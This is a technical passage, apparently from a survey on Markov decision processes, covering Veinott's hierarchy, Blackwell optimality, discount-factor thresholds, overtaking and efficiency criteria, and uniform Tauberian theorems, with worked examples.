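Raw finite-horizon totals can't reproduce all of Veinott's hierarchy. If a stationary policy does not cycle, its total over m steps is m times the gain, plus the bias, plus a term that vanishes as m grows, so in the limit the totals can't separate policies with the same gain and bias. Sladký (1974), in *On the Set of Optimal Controls for Markov Chains with Rewards*, proved that repeated summation recovers the rest of the hierarchy, one order per further summation. For example, A's lead over D at each horizon from 1 upwards is 2, 0, 0, 0, …. The long-run average of this sequence is zero, so the two policies tie. Replacing each entry with the sum of the entries up to it gives 2, 2, 2,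 …, which has an average of 2, so A ranks above D. A designer could therefore select A without a discount factor, but only by replacing the total over a long run with a less natural quantity.

Small errors also matter more in such a hierarchy than in a single score. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) gives an example in which one policy settles at a reward of 2 per step and another at 2 + θ, but the first collects more reward on the way. The first policy is better if θ is exactly zero, because it has the higher bias, but the second is better if θ is positive, however small, because it has the higher gain. An agent that estimates θ from noisy data can never establish that θ is exactly zero.

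Boone and Tuynman's algorithm treats near-ties as ties, with a tolerance that shrinks as data accumulate. If the agent can get from any state to any other, the probability that the algorithm recommends a wrong policy goes to zero at every order of the hierarchy. But an algorithm can be guaranteed to stop at a finite time, with any chosen level of confidence that its recommendation is right, only if a single policy satisfies the optimality equations for gain and bias.

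### Where the hierarchy ends

Sladký proved that in an MDP with r states, a policy that is r-discount optimal is also n-discount optimal for every larger n. For a given policy, the coefficients of each order form a list of r numbers, one for each starting state, and multiplying a list by a fixed matrix gives the next. At most r such lists can be linearly independent. If an alternative action ties with the policy's own action at every order up to r, then every later list is a linear combination of lists on which the two actions already tie, so they tie at every later order too.

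Dewanto and Gallagher report a sharper bound from later work. The hierarchy ends no later than the order equal to the number of states minus the number of recurrent classes under a Blackwell optimal policy. A recurrent class is a set of states that the policy never leaves once it enters, and within which it keeps returning to every state. In the four-stream example, the state that gives 1 forever and the state that gives 0 forever are each a recurrent class, so the bound is 4 − 2 = 2, but the hierarchy ends at order 1.

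Dewanto and Gallagher also say that when every policy has only one recurrent class, the hierarchy ends at the number of states minus two. This is one too low, as an example with three states shows:

- At the start, the agent can take the fast route, which gives 0 and leads straight to the end state.
- Alternatively, it can take the slow route, which gives 1. With probability ½ the agent stays at the start, and with probability ½ it moves to a middle state.
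- The middle state gives 5 per step, and the agent leaves it for the end state with probability ½ per step.
- The end state gives 4 for ever.

The fast route has a discounted total of 4/(1−γ) − 4. An agent that always takes the slow route gets 4(1−γ)²/(2−γ)² more. From the start state, both policies have a gain of 4, a bias of −4 and a y₁ of 4, so they tie at orders −1, 0 and 1. They first differ at order 2, so the sharper bound of 3 − 1 = 2 is exact.

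The hierarchy can also end early. If only one policy satisfies the optimality equations for gain and bias, it is the only optimal policy at order 0 and at every order above. In the four-stream example, A and D both satisfy them, so one more order is needed. The algorithm of O'Sullivan and Veinott (2017) computes a policy that is optimal at every order by working through the orders in turn. Grand-Clément and Petrik report that it solves three linear programs at each of |S| + 1 stages, where |S| is the number of states, which makes 15 linear programs for the four-stream example.

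### Blackwell's existence theorem

A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor above some threshold. This is equivalent to optimality at every order of Veinott's hierarchy. Blackwell (1962), in *Discrete dynamic programming*, treated the undiscounted problem as a limiting case of the discounted one and proved that every finite MDP has a stationary Blackwell optimal policy. The proof below follows Grand-Clément and Petrik's version of the textbook argument.

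A standard result about discounting is that, for each discount factor γ below one, some deterministic stationary policy is optimal from every starting state, even among policies that depend on the whole history. Such a policy assigns one action to each state, so with |A| actions and |S| states there are at most |A|^|S| such policies. The search for a Blackwell optimal policy can be limited to this finite set.

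For any one such policy, the value from each starting state is a rational function of γ, meaning a ratio of polynomials. If P is the matrix of the policy's transition probabilities and r is the vector of its expected rewards, then its values v satisfy v = r + γPv. This is a system of linear equations with matrix I − γP, so Cramer's rule gives each entry of v as a ratio of two determinants, each a polynomial in γ.

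The difference between two rational functions is also rational, and a rational function that is not zero everywhere has only finitely many zeros. From any starting state, the values of two policies are therefore either equal for every γ or cross at finitely many points below one. Since there are finitely many pairs of policies and finitely many starting states, there are finitely many crossings. Above the largest crossing, the ranking of policies from each state stays the same, so a policy that is optimal at one such γ is optimal at all of them and is therefore Blackwell optimal.

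In the four-stream example, A and C cross at a discount factor of 7/8, C and D at about 0.879, and B and C at 10/11. No other pair crosses below one. The proof therefore guarantees a fixed ranking only above 10/11, although A is already optimal from 7/8. The crossing at 10/11 doesn't change which policy is optimal, because B and C are both worse than A there.

The same reasoning shows that the range of γ from 0 to 1 divides into finitely many segments, each with a policy that is optimal throughout it, a result Dewanto and Gallagher credit to Richard Smallwood in 1966. In the example, C is optimal up to 7/8 and A from there on. The reasoning also shows that any two Blackwell optimal policies have the same value at every γ, because their values are rational functions of γ that agree for all γ close to one, and two rational functions that agree at infinitely many points are identical. The policies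 therefore have the same gain, bias and higher coefficients.

With infinitely many states, both finiteness steps can fail. In the waiting problem, the values of stopping at step k and at step k + 1 cross only once for γ between zero and one, at γ = 1 − 1/k². These crossings get arbitrarily close to one as k grows, so no policy stays optimal as γ approaches one.

Even with only two policies, discounted value may not be a rational function of the discount factor. Suppose the agent chooses once between a constant reward of ½ and a sequence of ones and zeros in runs that double in length, which an environment with infinitely many states can generate by counting steps. As the discount factor approaches 1, the discounted value of the sequence keeps oscillating around ½, so the better choice switches infinitely often and neither is Blackwell optimal.

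An infinite set of possible transition probabilities can have the same effect even when the states and actions are finite. In a robust MDP, an adversary chooses the transition probabilities from a given set. Grand-Clément and colleagues construct one where the worst-case values of two policies cross infinitely often near γ = 1. At a sequence of discount factors approaching 1, the optimal policy is unique and keeps changing, so letting the agent use memory doesn't help. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that Blackwell optimal policies do exist if the adversary's choices for each state and action form a polyhedron, a set with flat sides and finitely many corners.

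Risk aversion causes a different failure, because the finite list of stationary policies may no longer contain the optimum. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* replaces the expected discounted total S with (1/θ) ln E[e^(θS)], where a negative θ penalises variability. Discounting shrinks later rewards, so after n steps the agent acts as if its risk parameter were θγⁿ. The best rule can therefore change from step to step, and there are infinitely many sequences of rules. A weaker result holds if every state can follow every other in one step. For each n, once γ is close enough to one, using the discounted optimum's step-n rule at every step maximises the risk-sensitive average.

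*Average, Sensitive and Blackwell Optimal Policies in Denumerable Markov Decision Chains* gives conditions under which the Laurent expansion holds and Veinott's optimality equations have solutions at every order, even when the state space is countably infinite. Finite MDPs satisfy these conditions automatically. When the agent can't observe the state directly, its beliefs about the state take infinitely many values. *Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation* shows that a Blackwell optimal policy may not exist in this case, but a Blackwell ε-optimal policy exists for every ε > 0.

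### Overtaking and efficient policies

Economists and control theorists often prefer to compare total rewards directly, without a discount factor. A policy is overtaking optimal if, against every other policy, the lower limit of its lead in total reward is at least zero as the horizon grows. This means that, for any positive margin, the policy trails each alternative by no more than that margin once the horizon is long enough. In the four-stream example, A and D are both overtaking optimal because they tie from step 2 onwards and lead B by 3.

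This criterion is easy to justify, but it can fail to select any policy even in a small finite MDP. Jonsson (2017), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, adapts an example from Eric Denardo and Bruce Miller with three states and no chance. The agent chooses once between the streams

2, 0, 2, 0, 2, … and c, 2, 0, 2, 0, …

The first stream leads by 2 − c after an odd number of steps and trails by c after an even number. If c lies strictly between 0 and 2, the lead keeps alternating, so neither stream is overtaking optimal. The average-reward criterion, by contrast, is too permissive here. Both streams have a gain of 1, so the agent could take the first stream even if c were a million.

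Jonsson calls the average-reward criterion unselective and the overtaking criterion overselective. Veinott's compromise was to average the lead over horizons. In this example the average lead of the first stream is 1 − c, so the agent should take that stream if c is below 1 and the other if c is above 1. This criterion is called average overtaking optimality. Denardo and Miller (1968) proved in *An Optimality Condition for Discrete Dynamic Programming with no Discounting* that a finite MDP always has a stationary policy that satisfies it. In such MDPs it is also equivalent to bias optimality. If c is exactly 1, the streams have equal bias, but the discounted total of the first is higher by (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), so only the first is Blackwell optimal.

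Another response is to weaken the overtaking comparison. A policy is weakly overtaking optimal if, against each rival, the upper limit of its lead is at least zero. It may trail badly most of the time, provided that its shortfall keeps returning to nearly zero. Schochetman and Smith (2004), in *Optimality Criteria for Deterministic Discrete Time Infinite Horizon Optimization*, show how permissive this is with an example of two plans. The first costs 1 at every step. The second costs 2 at step 1, 4 at step 3, 8 at step 7 and so on, and nothing at the other steps. Their total costs are equal after 2, 6, 14, … steps, and the second plan's total is higher at all other times. Both plans are weakly overtaking optimal, although the second plan's running average cost keeps returning to 2.

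Schochetman and Smith favour a criterion called efficiency. A plan is efficient if, at every step N, no other plan reaches the same state with a higher total reward (or, in their formulation, a lower total cost). This avoids comparing plans that end up in different states. An efficient plan always exists when there are finitely many states and actions at each step. A plan that is optimal for N steps is the best way to reach each state on its path, because a better way to reach any of them would improve the whole plan. As N grows, some subsequence of these plans converges, and the limit is efficient.

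But an efficient plan can have a poor average. In the four-stream example, B is inefficient because A reaches the same state after one step with 3 more reward. A and D are efficient. C leads to a state that gives 0 forever, which the agent should avoid, but C is still efficient because no other choice ever reaches that state.

The same weakness appears in a problem from Schochetman and Smith that amounts to the waiting problem with lasting rewards, restated in costs. Only one path leads to each state, so every plan is efficient, including waiting forever. No plan is optimal under any of the other criteria they compare. An efficient plan is guaranteed to exist here because the efficiency criterion accepts the limit of the finite-horizon optimal plans, even when that limit is the worst plan available.

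Schochetman and Smith therefore look for conditions under which efficiency is enough. If costs are bounded, and an agent following any plan can reach the states of any other plan within a bounded number of steps, then every efficient plan is average optimal. Suppose the four-stream example also had a move, with no reward, from the state that gives 1 to the state that gives 0. An agent could then follow A for nine steps, collect 11, and move into C's state at step 10. C reaches that state with only 10, so it is no longer efficient. Efficient and overtaking optimal plans coincide under a stronger condition, which requires that after a long enough time the agent can switch to the states of another plan at a total cost as close to zero as required.

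### Whether to break the last tie

Blackwell optimality is the most selective criterion in the hierarchy, but an agent that values all steps equally has a reason to stop earlier. Jonsson lists five conditions on how such an agent should rank reward streams:

- A stream is better if it gives at least as much at every step and more at some step.
- Swapping two rewards within a stream makes no difference.
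- If one stream has the higher total at every horizon beyond some point, it is at least as good.
- Delaying two streams by one step, and putting the same first reward before both, does not change their ranking.
- Adding the same stream to both does not change their ranking.

Jonsson proves that if a ranking satisfies all five conditions, any policy it makes optimal among stationary policies is average overtaking optimal, and therefore bias optimal. Average reward violates the condition on improvements because it ranks A and B equally. Blackwell optimality violates the condition on swaps because D is A with its first two rewards exchanged, yet only A is Blackwell optimal. This preference for A comes from discounting, and it persists as γ approaches one.

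A slight preference for the earlier reward may be harmless or even useful in a robot. Jonsson's conditions matter most when the steps stand for successive generations. Choosing A over D then gives the first generation the larger benefit only because that generation comes first.

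## How close to one the discount factor must be

A Blackwell optimal policy is optimal for every discount factor above some threshold, but the definition doesn't give its value. Suppose an agent chooses once between two options. The first gives a reward of 0.9 per step forever, starting now. The second gives no reward for n steps and then 1 per step forever. Their normalised discounted values are 0.9 and γⁿ, so waiting is better only if γ is above 0.9^(1/n).

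| Steps without reward (n) | Threshold for γ | 1/(1 − γ) at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98952 | 95 |
| 100 | 0.99895 | 950 |
| 1,000 | 0.99989 | 9,492 |

In each of these environments, waiting is optimal if γ is above a certain threshold, which is less than one. The threshold approaches one as n grows, so a designer who knows n can choose a γ that works, but no single γ works for every n. For example, an agent with γ = 0.999 will wait for up to 105 steps. If n is 106, the agent takes 0.9 per step forever and gives up a tenth of the best long-run average.

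The threshold can also be close to one without a long wait. Grand-Clément and Petrik give an example with two states. The agent can stay in the first state for no reward, or take a reward of −1 to move to the second state, which gives ε per step forever. Moving is better only if γ is above 1/(1 + ε), which is about 0.999 for ε = 0.001. Equivalently, the interest rate ρ = (1 − γ)/γ must be below ε. So any bound on the threshold must depend on the rewards and transition probabilities, not only on the numbers of states and actions.

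### The Blackwell discount factor

Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor, γ_bw, as the smallest number such that, for every γ between it and one, the discount-optimal policies are exactly the Blackwell optimal ones. Blackwell's definition uses a different threshold, above which a given Blackwell optimal policy remains optimal. Policies that are not Blackwell optimal may tie with it above that threshold, so a program that solves the discounted problem could return one of them.

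Their example has three choices:

- The first pays 1 immediately and nothing afterwards, so it is worth 1 at every γ.
- The second is worth 6γ − 8γ², which exceeds 1 only between γ = ¼ and γ = ½.
- The third is worth (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ², which rises to exactly 1 at γ = ¾ and is lower everywhere else.

The first choice is the only Blackwell optimal one, and it is optimal for every γ from ½ upwards, so Blackwell's threshold is ½. At γ = ¾ the third choice is also optimal, although its undiscounted total is only 8/9. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore ¾. Dewanto and Gallagher use the symbol γ_Bw for Blackwell's threshold and treat every γ from there upwards as sufficient, but ¾ is not sufficient.

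The difference matters more for a guarantee than for a typical choice of γ. Above Blackwell's threshold, a policy that isn't Blackwell optimal can tie with one that is at only finitely many discount factors. The difference would affect a designer only if they chose one of those values exactly, or came close enough for rounding errors to matter.

A more practical danger is that the optimal policy can stay the same over a wide range of γ and then change. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that, for any even number of chosen points between 0 and 1, there is an MDP with only two policies whose optimal policy switches at exactly those points. One policy collects 1 and stops. The other collects a sequence of rewards whose discounted total is a polynomial in γ, and the rewards can be chosen so that this polynomial crosses 1 at those points. Finding the same optimal policy at γ = 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 therefore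 does not prove that the policy is Blackwell optimal.

### Bounds on the threshold

Grand-Clément and Petrik also give an upper bound on γ_bw. Suppose that all transition probabilities and rewards are fractions with a common denominator m, and that no reward has a numerator larger than R in absolute value. For an MDP with |S| states, let N = 2|S| − 1 and L = 2|S| · R · m^(2|S|) · 4^|S|. Then

γ_bw < 1 − η, where η = 1 / (2 N^(N/2+2) (L + 1)^N).

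The conference version of their paper describes m as a number of bits, but the proof requires m to be the common denominator. If m were a number of bits, the two-state example would violate the bound, because ε = 2^(−k) takes only about k bits to write but puts the threshold within about 2^(−k) of one.

The proof uses the fact that the values of two policies cross at a root of a polynomial in γ. Multiplying this polynomial by a power of m makes its coefficients integers. It has degree at most N and a root at γ = 1. A 1979 theorem by Siegfried Rump gives a minimum distance between distinct roots of an integer polynomial, in terms of its degree and the size of its coefficients. Any crossing below γ = 1 must therefore be at least this distance from 1.

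Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, obtain a much better bound. It also covers games in which two opponents each control some of the states. If the rewards are whole numbers no larger than W in absolute value and the probabilities have common denominator M, the interest rate at the threshold is at least

1 / (4W · M^(|S|−1) · C(|S| + 1, ⌊(|S| + 1)/2⌋)),

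where C is the binomial coefficient. Two changes account for most of the improvement. First, a policy is discount-optimal if no change of action in a single state improves it, so the proof compares only policies that differ in one state. This roughly halves the degree of the polynomials. Second, the proof uses the interest rate as the variable, so γ = 1 becomes ρ = 0. A simple bound by Cauchy then keeps the positive roots away from zero, and the proof no longer needs a minimum distance between arbitrary roots.

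Allamigeon and colleagues also construct an environment that shows how much room for improvement remains. The agent can stay at the start for no reward, or try to reach a state that gives 1 per step forever. To get there, it must win |S| − 1 gambles in a row, each with probability 1/M. Each attempt carries a penalty of 2W − 1, and losing any gamble sends the agent back to the start. It needs M^(|S|−1) attempts on average, so it should try only if the interest rate is below about 1/((2W − 1)M^(|S|−1)). With ten states, a fair coin and a penalty of 1, the agent needs nine heads in a row, which takes 512 attempts on average, so it should try only if γ is above about 0.998.

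The required γ is far closer to one when probabilities are specified more finely. The following figures are for ten states, where all probabilities and rewards are multiples of 0.01 and rewards lie between −1 and 1.

| Result | Distance of γ from one |
|---|---|
| Always sufficient, by Grand-Clément and Petrik's bound | about 10^(−952) |
| Always sufficient, by Allamigeon and colleagues' bound | about 5 × 10^(−24) |
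| Necessary in the gambling example | at most about 5 × 10^(−21) |

So even the best possible bound for this class must require γ to be within about 5 × 10^(−21) of one. Requiring only average-reward optimality instead of Blackwell optimality would not allow a smaller γ in the gambling example, because the two policies have different gains, 0 and 1. Allamigeon and colleagues prove that the required distance from one shrinks faster than any power of the number of states in some deterministic environments too.

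But these are worst cases, and a general bound can be far stricter than an ordinary environment requires. With n = 1,000, the delayed-reward choice needs γ to be within only about 0.0001 of one, while the bound of Allamigeon and colleagues requires it to be within 10^(−301). They also cite a 1996 result by Zwick and Paterson for deterministic environments, which guarantees average optimality once 1/(1 − γ) exceeds 8W|S|³. For the same choice, this requires γ to be within about 10^(−11) of one.

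### Solving a discounted problem instead

Any upper bound on γ_bw reduces the search for a Blackwell optimal policy to an ordinary discounted problem. A policy that is discount-optimal for a γ at or above the bound is Blackwell optimal, and therefore also average optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik describe this as the first such reduction that makes no assumption about how the states connect. They extend it to robust MDPs in which the adversary's choices form certain polyhedra.

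The running time depends on the method. Policy iteration repeatedly evaluates a policy and improves it, and the guaranteed upper limits on its number of rounds grow at least in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), which makes them useless when 1/(1 − γ) is 10^23. Linear programming is better suited because its running time depends on how many digits it takes to write the problem down. Even when 1 − γ is 10^(−952), writing it takes only about 3,200 binary digits. One linear program with very long numbers therefore replaces the sequence of linear programs in O'Sullivan and Veinott's method, and the running time is still polynomial in the length of the input.

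A designer can also avoid choosing a γ by calculating with rational functions. In the two-state example, paying 1 changes the discounted total by −1 + ε/ρ. For any positive ε, the term ε/ρ exceeds 1 when ρ is small enough, so paying is better near γ = 1. A program can make this comparison from the coefficients alone. In 1985 Hordijk and colleagues used series of this kind in the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Their version finds a Blackwell optimal policy in finitely many steps, but with no guaranteed limit on the number. Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan (2025) returned to the approach in *Efficient Computation of Blackwell Optimal Policies using Rational Functions*, and Boone and Tuynman credit them with new guarantees on the running time.

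*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also applies the polynomial argument to language model training, to study the policies that take the shortest path among those that succeed as often as possible.

### Just above the threshold

An exact solver needs only a γ above γ_bw, but an approximate solver needs some margin. *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Denis, 2019) studies tasks with a small reward nearby and a large one far away. If the small reward is r per step and a reward of 1 per step lies H steps away, staying near the small reward maximizes discounted reward when r is above γ^H, the same condition as in the delayed-reward choice. A designer who knows the distance and both rewards can calculate the threshold for γ. Denis proves that knowing only two of these three is not enough, because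 whatever γ the designer picks, there is a task consistent with the known facts for which it is too small. The resulting policy does not even achieve the best average reward in that task.

Suppose r = 0.001 and H = 1,000, so the threshold is about 0.9931. At γ = 0.9932, staying has a normalised value of 0.00100 and leaving has a value of 0.00109. A solver with a tolerance of 0.001 could return either policy, although staying earns an average reward of 0.001 and leaving earns an average of 1. A policy can therefore nearly match the Blackwell optimal policy's value at a γ above the threshold and still lose nearly all of the long-run reward.

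Denis tested this with delayed Q-learning, an algorithm that, with high probability, finds a policy within a chosen tolerance of the optimum. In the first test, γ was less than 10^(−10) above the threshold of about 0.847, and the tolerance was 0.05. All five runs ended with the policy that takes the small reward, after about 26 billion samples each. In the second test, γ was 0.85 and the tolerance was 0.1, and all five runs found the Blackwell optimal policy, after about 100 billion samples each. This evidence comes from only one small environment, in a paper that Denis marked as work in progress. The algorithm also did not guarantee the success at 0.85, because the two policies' values differed by only about 0.0025, far less than the tolerance.

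Raising γ further gives a wider margin. With r = 0.001 and H = 1,000, an agent with γ = 0.999 values leaving at 0.37 and staying at 0.001, so a moderately accurate solver would choose correctly. But Allamigeon and colleagues note that some methods that learn without a model of the environment need resources that grow roughly as 1/(1 − γ)³, so going from 0.9932 to 0.999 would multiply them by about 300.

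### Too close to one

Fixed-precision arithmetic also puts an upper limit on γ. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that if γ is too close to one, the calculation may recover only gain or bias optimality. The four reward streams from the account of gain and bias illustrate this. A gives 3 and then 1 forever, B gives 0 and then 1 forever, and D gives 1, then 3, then 1 forever. C gives 10 once, and its discounted total is far lower than the others at these discount factors. Suppose the computer rounds each discounted total to seven significant digits, roughly the precision of the 32-bit numbers common in machine learning.

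| γ | Total for A | Total for D | Total for B | Best after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 1,002 | 1,001.998 | 999 | A |
| 0.9999 | 10,002 | 10,001.9998 | 9,999 | A and D |
| 0.99999999 | 100,000,002 | 100,000,001.99999998 | 99,999,999 | A, B and D |

At γ = 0.999 the computer finds the Blackwell optimal choice. At 0.9999 it can only narrow the options to the bias optimal choices, and at 0.99999999 only to the gain optimal ones. The total grows like 1/(1 − γ), while a difference at order n of Veinott's hierarchy is proportional to (1 − γ)ⁿ, so the difference as a share of the total is proportional to (1 − γ)^(n+1). As γ approaches one, rounding therefore removes the highest-order differences first. Normalising doesn't help, because it scales the total and the difference equally.

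Dewanto and Gallagher conclude that γ should lie between the threshold and a practical upper limit that depends on the implementation. In some environments no such γ exists. The gambling example with probabilities in hundredths needs a γ within about 5 × 10^(−21) of one, but the largest number below one in the standard 64-bit format differs from one by about 10^(−16). Grand-Clément and Petrik's reduction therefore needs higher-precision arithmetic in such cases.

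### When the environment has to be estimated

So far, the designer has known the rewards and transition probabilities exactly. When they are estimated from data, a small error can make the threshold jump. In Boone and Tuynman's near-tie, one policy earns 3 on the first step and 2 per step afterwards, and another earns 2 + θ on every step. For positive θ, the second policy is better when γ is above 1 − θ, so the threshold rises towards one as θ falls towards zero. At θ = 0, the second policy never makes up the 1 it loses on the first step, so the first is optimal at every γ and the threshold is 0.

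A small estimation error can therefore reverse the ranking. If θ is exactly zero and the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, half the time the estimated environment has a positive θ and its Blackwell optimal policy is the wrong one. More data make the error smaller but no less likely to be positive, so the probability of choosing the wrong policy stays at one half.

The shrinking tolerance in Boone and Tuynman's algorithm avoids this problem. The algorithm explores by choosing actions uniformly at random. After t steps its tolerance is t^(−1/4), while typical estimation errors shrink faster, roughly as t^(−1/2). After a million steps the tolerance is about 0.03 and the typical error about 0.001. The estimated difference between truly tied options therefore ends up within the tolerance, and the algorithm correctly uses the next order of the hierarchy to break the tie. However,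 the algorithm is slow to recognize small but real differences. The tolerance takes 100 million steps to fall to 0.01, so until about then the algorithm may treat θ = 0.01 as a tie and recommend the wrong policy.

Even so, the learner can know when to stop only if exactly one policy satisfies the optimality equations for gain and bias. Boone and Tuynman call a policy that satisfies them Bellman optimal.

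To prove this limit, Boone and Tuynman show that if there are several Bellman optimal policies, at least two of them can each be made the only gain optimal policy by an arbitrarily small change to the environment. The change slightly lowers the reward for every action the chosen policy doesn't take, then gives every action a tiny chance of sending the agent to a random state, with a small adjustment to the rewards. The agent now keeps returning to every state, so a disadvantage that it used to suffer once recurs forever and lowers the average reward. A learner that stopped after finitely many observations would probably have made the same recommendation in either altered environment, and that recommendation would be wrong in at least one of them.

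This limit also applies to a learner that wants only the best average reward. But if only one policy is Bellman optimal, it remains the only one in all sufficiently similar environments. The learner can calculate how similar they must be and stop once its data rule out all less similar environments.

Boone and Tuynman suggest that learners aim for near-optimal policies instead. In the example with θ, an agent with γ = 0.99 picks the wrong policy for the long run only if θ is below 0.01, so it never loses more than 0.01 per step on average. Dewanto and Gallagher cite a general result of this kind by Jin and Sidford, in which the required γ depends on the acceptable loss and a property of the environment, so the designer still has to know something about the environment. In the delayed-reward choice, for example, an agent with γ = 0.99 loses 0.1 per step whenever n is above 10.

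## Uniform convergence and agents that do not know their horizon

A long horizon and a discount factor close to one both make an agent patient, and in a finite MDP they lead to the same best value. With infinitely many states, the two values may differ, and an agent that doesn't know its horizon may do worse than either.

### A fixed sequence of rewards

For any fixed, bounded sequence of rewards, the two limits agree. To see why, let A_n be the average of the first n rewards. The normalised discounted value is a weighted mean of these averages:

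(1 − γ)(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …) = the sum over n of (1 − γ)² n γ^(n−1) A_n.

The weights add up to one and are largest when n is near 1/(1 − γ). As γ approaches one, the weight on any fixed number of early averages goes to zero. So if the averages converge, the discounted value converges to the same limit. If the averages oscillate, the discounted value may oscillate too, but its lower and upper limits lie between those of the averages.

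The converse, that the averages converge whenever the discounted value does, is harder to prove. Oliu Barton and Vigeral (2018), in *A uniform Tauberian theorem in optimal control*, trace it to a 1914 theorem by G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood. Theorems like this, which recover an ordinary limit from a smoothed one, are called Tauberian.

The theorem needs bounded rewards. The rewards 1, −2, 3, −4, … have a normalised discounted value of (1 − γ)/(1 + γ)², which goes to 0 as γ → 1, but their running averages alternate between about ½ and −½.

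### Choosing when to be rewarded

Lehrer and Sorin's 1992 problem shows how the two limits can differ once the agent has a choice. In a version that Renault uses, the agent chooses a number n at the start, then receives 0 for n steps, 1 for the next n steps and 0 after that.

If the agent knows that m steps count, it should choose n = m/2, which gives an average of ½. It can't do better, because it must go through at least as many zeros as it collects ones. With discounting, the normalised value of choosing n is

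(1 − γ)(γⁿ + … + γ^(2n−1)) = γⁿ − γ^(2n),

which is x − x² for x = γⁿ. The maximum is ¼, at x = ½. The best n is therefore the number of steps that carry half the discount weight, which is 69 when γ = 0.99. As γ goes to one the value tends to ¼, while the best m-step average tends to ½.

An agent with no horizon and no discount factor has no good choice. The plan n = 69 averages ½ over 138 steps, 0.05 over 1,380 steps and 0.005 over 13,800 steps. Its long-run average is 0, as is that of every other plan.

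| What the agent knows about the end | Best n | Value in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| The process ends after exactly m steps | m/2 | ½ |
| The process continues with probability γ after each step | about 0.69/(1 − γ) | ¼ |
| Nothing | none | 0 |

Choosing n at random helps only over a limited range of horizons. If the agent picks one of the 20 numbers 1, 2, 4, …, 524,288 with equal probability, its expected average is about 0.05 at every horizon from a hundred steps to a million. The expected average falls towards 0 beyond that range. Extending the range requires more numbers, which lowers the expected average throughout it.

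Oliu Barton and Vigeral give a physical version of the problem. The agent controls the acceleration of an object that starts at rest at position 0 and can never slow down. The agent earns 1 per unit of time while the object is between positions 1 and 2, and nothing elsewhere. The object takes at least as long to reach position 1 as it does to get from there to position 2, so the best values again tend to ½ for a known horizon and ¼ with discounting. If the object starts at rest at position 0.5, the limits are 0.67 and 0.38. The two limits still differ in a variant with a continuous reward and a closed, bounded set of states, so the difference doesn't depend on jumps in the reward or an unbounded set of states.

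Knowing its horizon can also encourage an agent to cause harm that arrives after the horizon. *Recursive games* (2015) adapts Lehrer and Sorin's problem so that the agent earns nothing until it jumps. If it jumps after n steps, it receives 1 per step for ever with probability ½. Otherwise it receives nothing for about another n steps and then −2 per step for ever. An agent that knows it has m steps should jump halfway through. Its expected average reward per step is about ¼, because the penalty would begin only as the horizon ends. Over an endless run, the same jump has an expected average of −½, so an agent that doesn't know its horizon should never jump.

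### Convergence at the same rate from every state

In the problem of choosing n, the best m-step average converges from every state, but the time it takes has no upper bound across states. If the agent has k ones left to collect before the zeros begin, its average over the first k steps is 1, but its m-step averages converge to 0 as m grows. So for every horizon m, some state has a best m-step average that differs from its limit by 1.

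Convergence is uniform over states if, for any tolerance, a single horizon is long enough for every state. Lehrer and Sorin proved in *A uniform tauberian theorem in dynamic programming* (1992) that the best m-step averages converge uniformly over states if and only if the best discounted values do, and that the two limits are then equal from every state. With finitely many states, convergence from each state is automatically uniform.

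One half of the proof shows that the limit of the discounted values can't be higher than the limit of the m-step values, and it needs no uniformity. A plan's discounted value is a weighted mean of its running averages, and no running average can exceed the best one for its length. The example is consistent with this, since the two limits there are ¼ and ½.

The other half has to show that the discounted values don't fall short. Let v be the limit of the best m-step averages from the starting state, and suppose that for long horizons the best average from every state is within δ of its own limit. Take a plan whose average over m steps is within δ of the best, so that it collects at least m(v − 2δ) in total. After s steps the agent is in some state z. The limit for z can't exceed v, because an agent at the start could go to z first and lose only s steps. Uniform convergence then means that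 the remaining m − s steps yield at most (m − s)(v + δ), provided that m − s is still large. The first s steps must therefore have yielded at least

m(v − 2δ) − (m − s)(v + δ) ≥ sv − 3mδ.

The plan's running average at step s is therefore at least v − 3δm/s. If δ is small enough, this bound is close to v from an early point in the plan until just before its end. Sorin and colleagues state as a separate result that, under uniform convergence, the running average stays near the limit value throughout any long, nearly optimal plan.

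The last step is to choose a discount factor that puts almost all its weight on these running averages. For example, if 1/(1 − γ) is a tenth of m, over 99% of the weight falls on averages taken between 1% and 99% of the way through the plan. The plan's discounted value is then also close to v. Oliu Barton and Vigeral prove the reverse implication, from discounted values to m-step values, with similar estimates.

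Uniformity matters because the state z changes with m. In the problem of choosing n, halfway through the best plan for m steps, the agent reaches a state with m/2 ones left. The limit for that state is 0, but the agent collects m/2 from it before the horizon. A longer horizon doesn't help, because the best plan then passes through a different state with more ones left.

The argument also assumes that whatever the agent can do on reaching z, it could also do if it started there. This is true of any MDP, but Oliu Barton and Vigeral worked with a more general set of allowed paths and at first assumed only that paths can be joined. Khlopin's *On an example for the Uniform Tauberian theorem in abstract control systems* (2017) gives a counterexample. An agent that starts at position 0 can leave it at any constant speed, but an agent that starts anywhere else never earns a reward. Both families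 of values converge uniformly, but from position 0 they converge to ½ and ¼. The theorem holds if what remains of an allowed path after any point is also an allowed path.

### Known and unknown horizons

The limit value v is the limit, if it exists, of the best m-step averages from a given starting state. It describes an agent that faces a long but known horizon.

The limit value v is also the uniform value if, for every ε > 0, a single policy has an average of at least v − ε over every long enough horizon. That policy can't depend on the horizon, so the uniform value describes an agent that knows only that its horizon will be long. "Uniform" here means across horizons, whereas in "uniform convergence" it means across starting states. The problem of choosing n has a limit value of ½ but no uniform value, because no single policy has a positive long-run average.

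A uniform value can exist without an optimal policy. The waiting problem with lasting rewards has a uniform value of 1, though no policy achieves it exactly.

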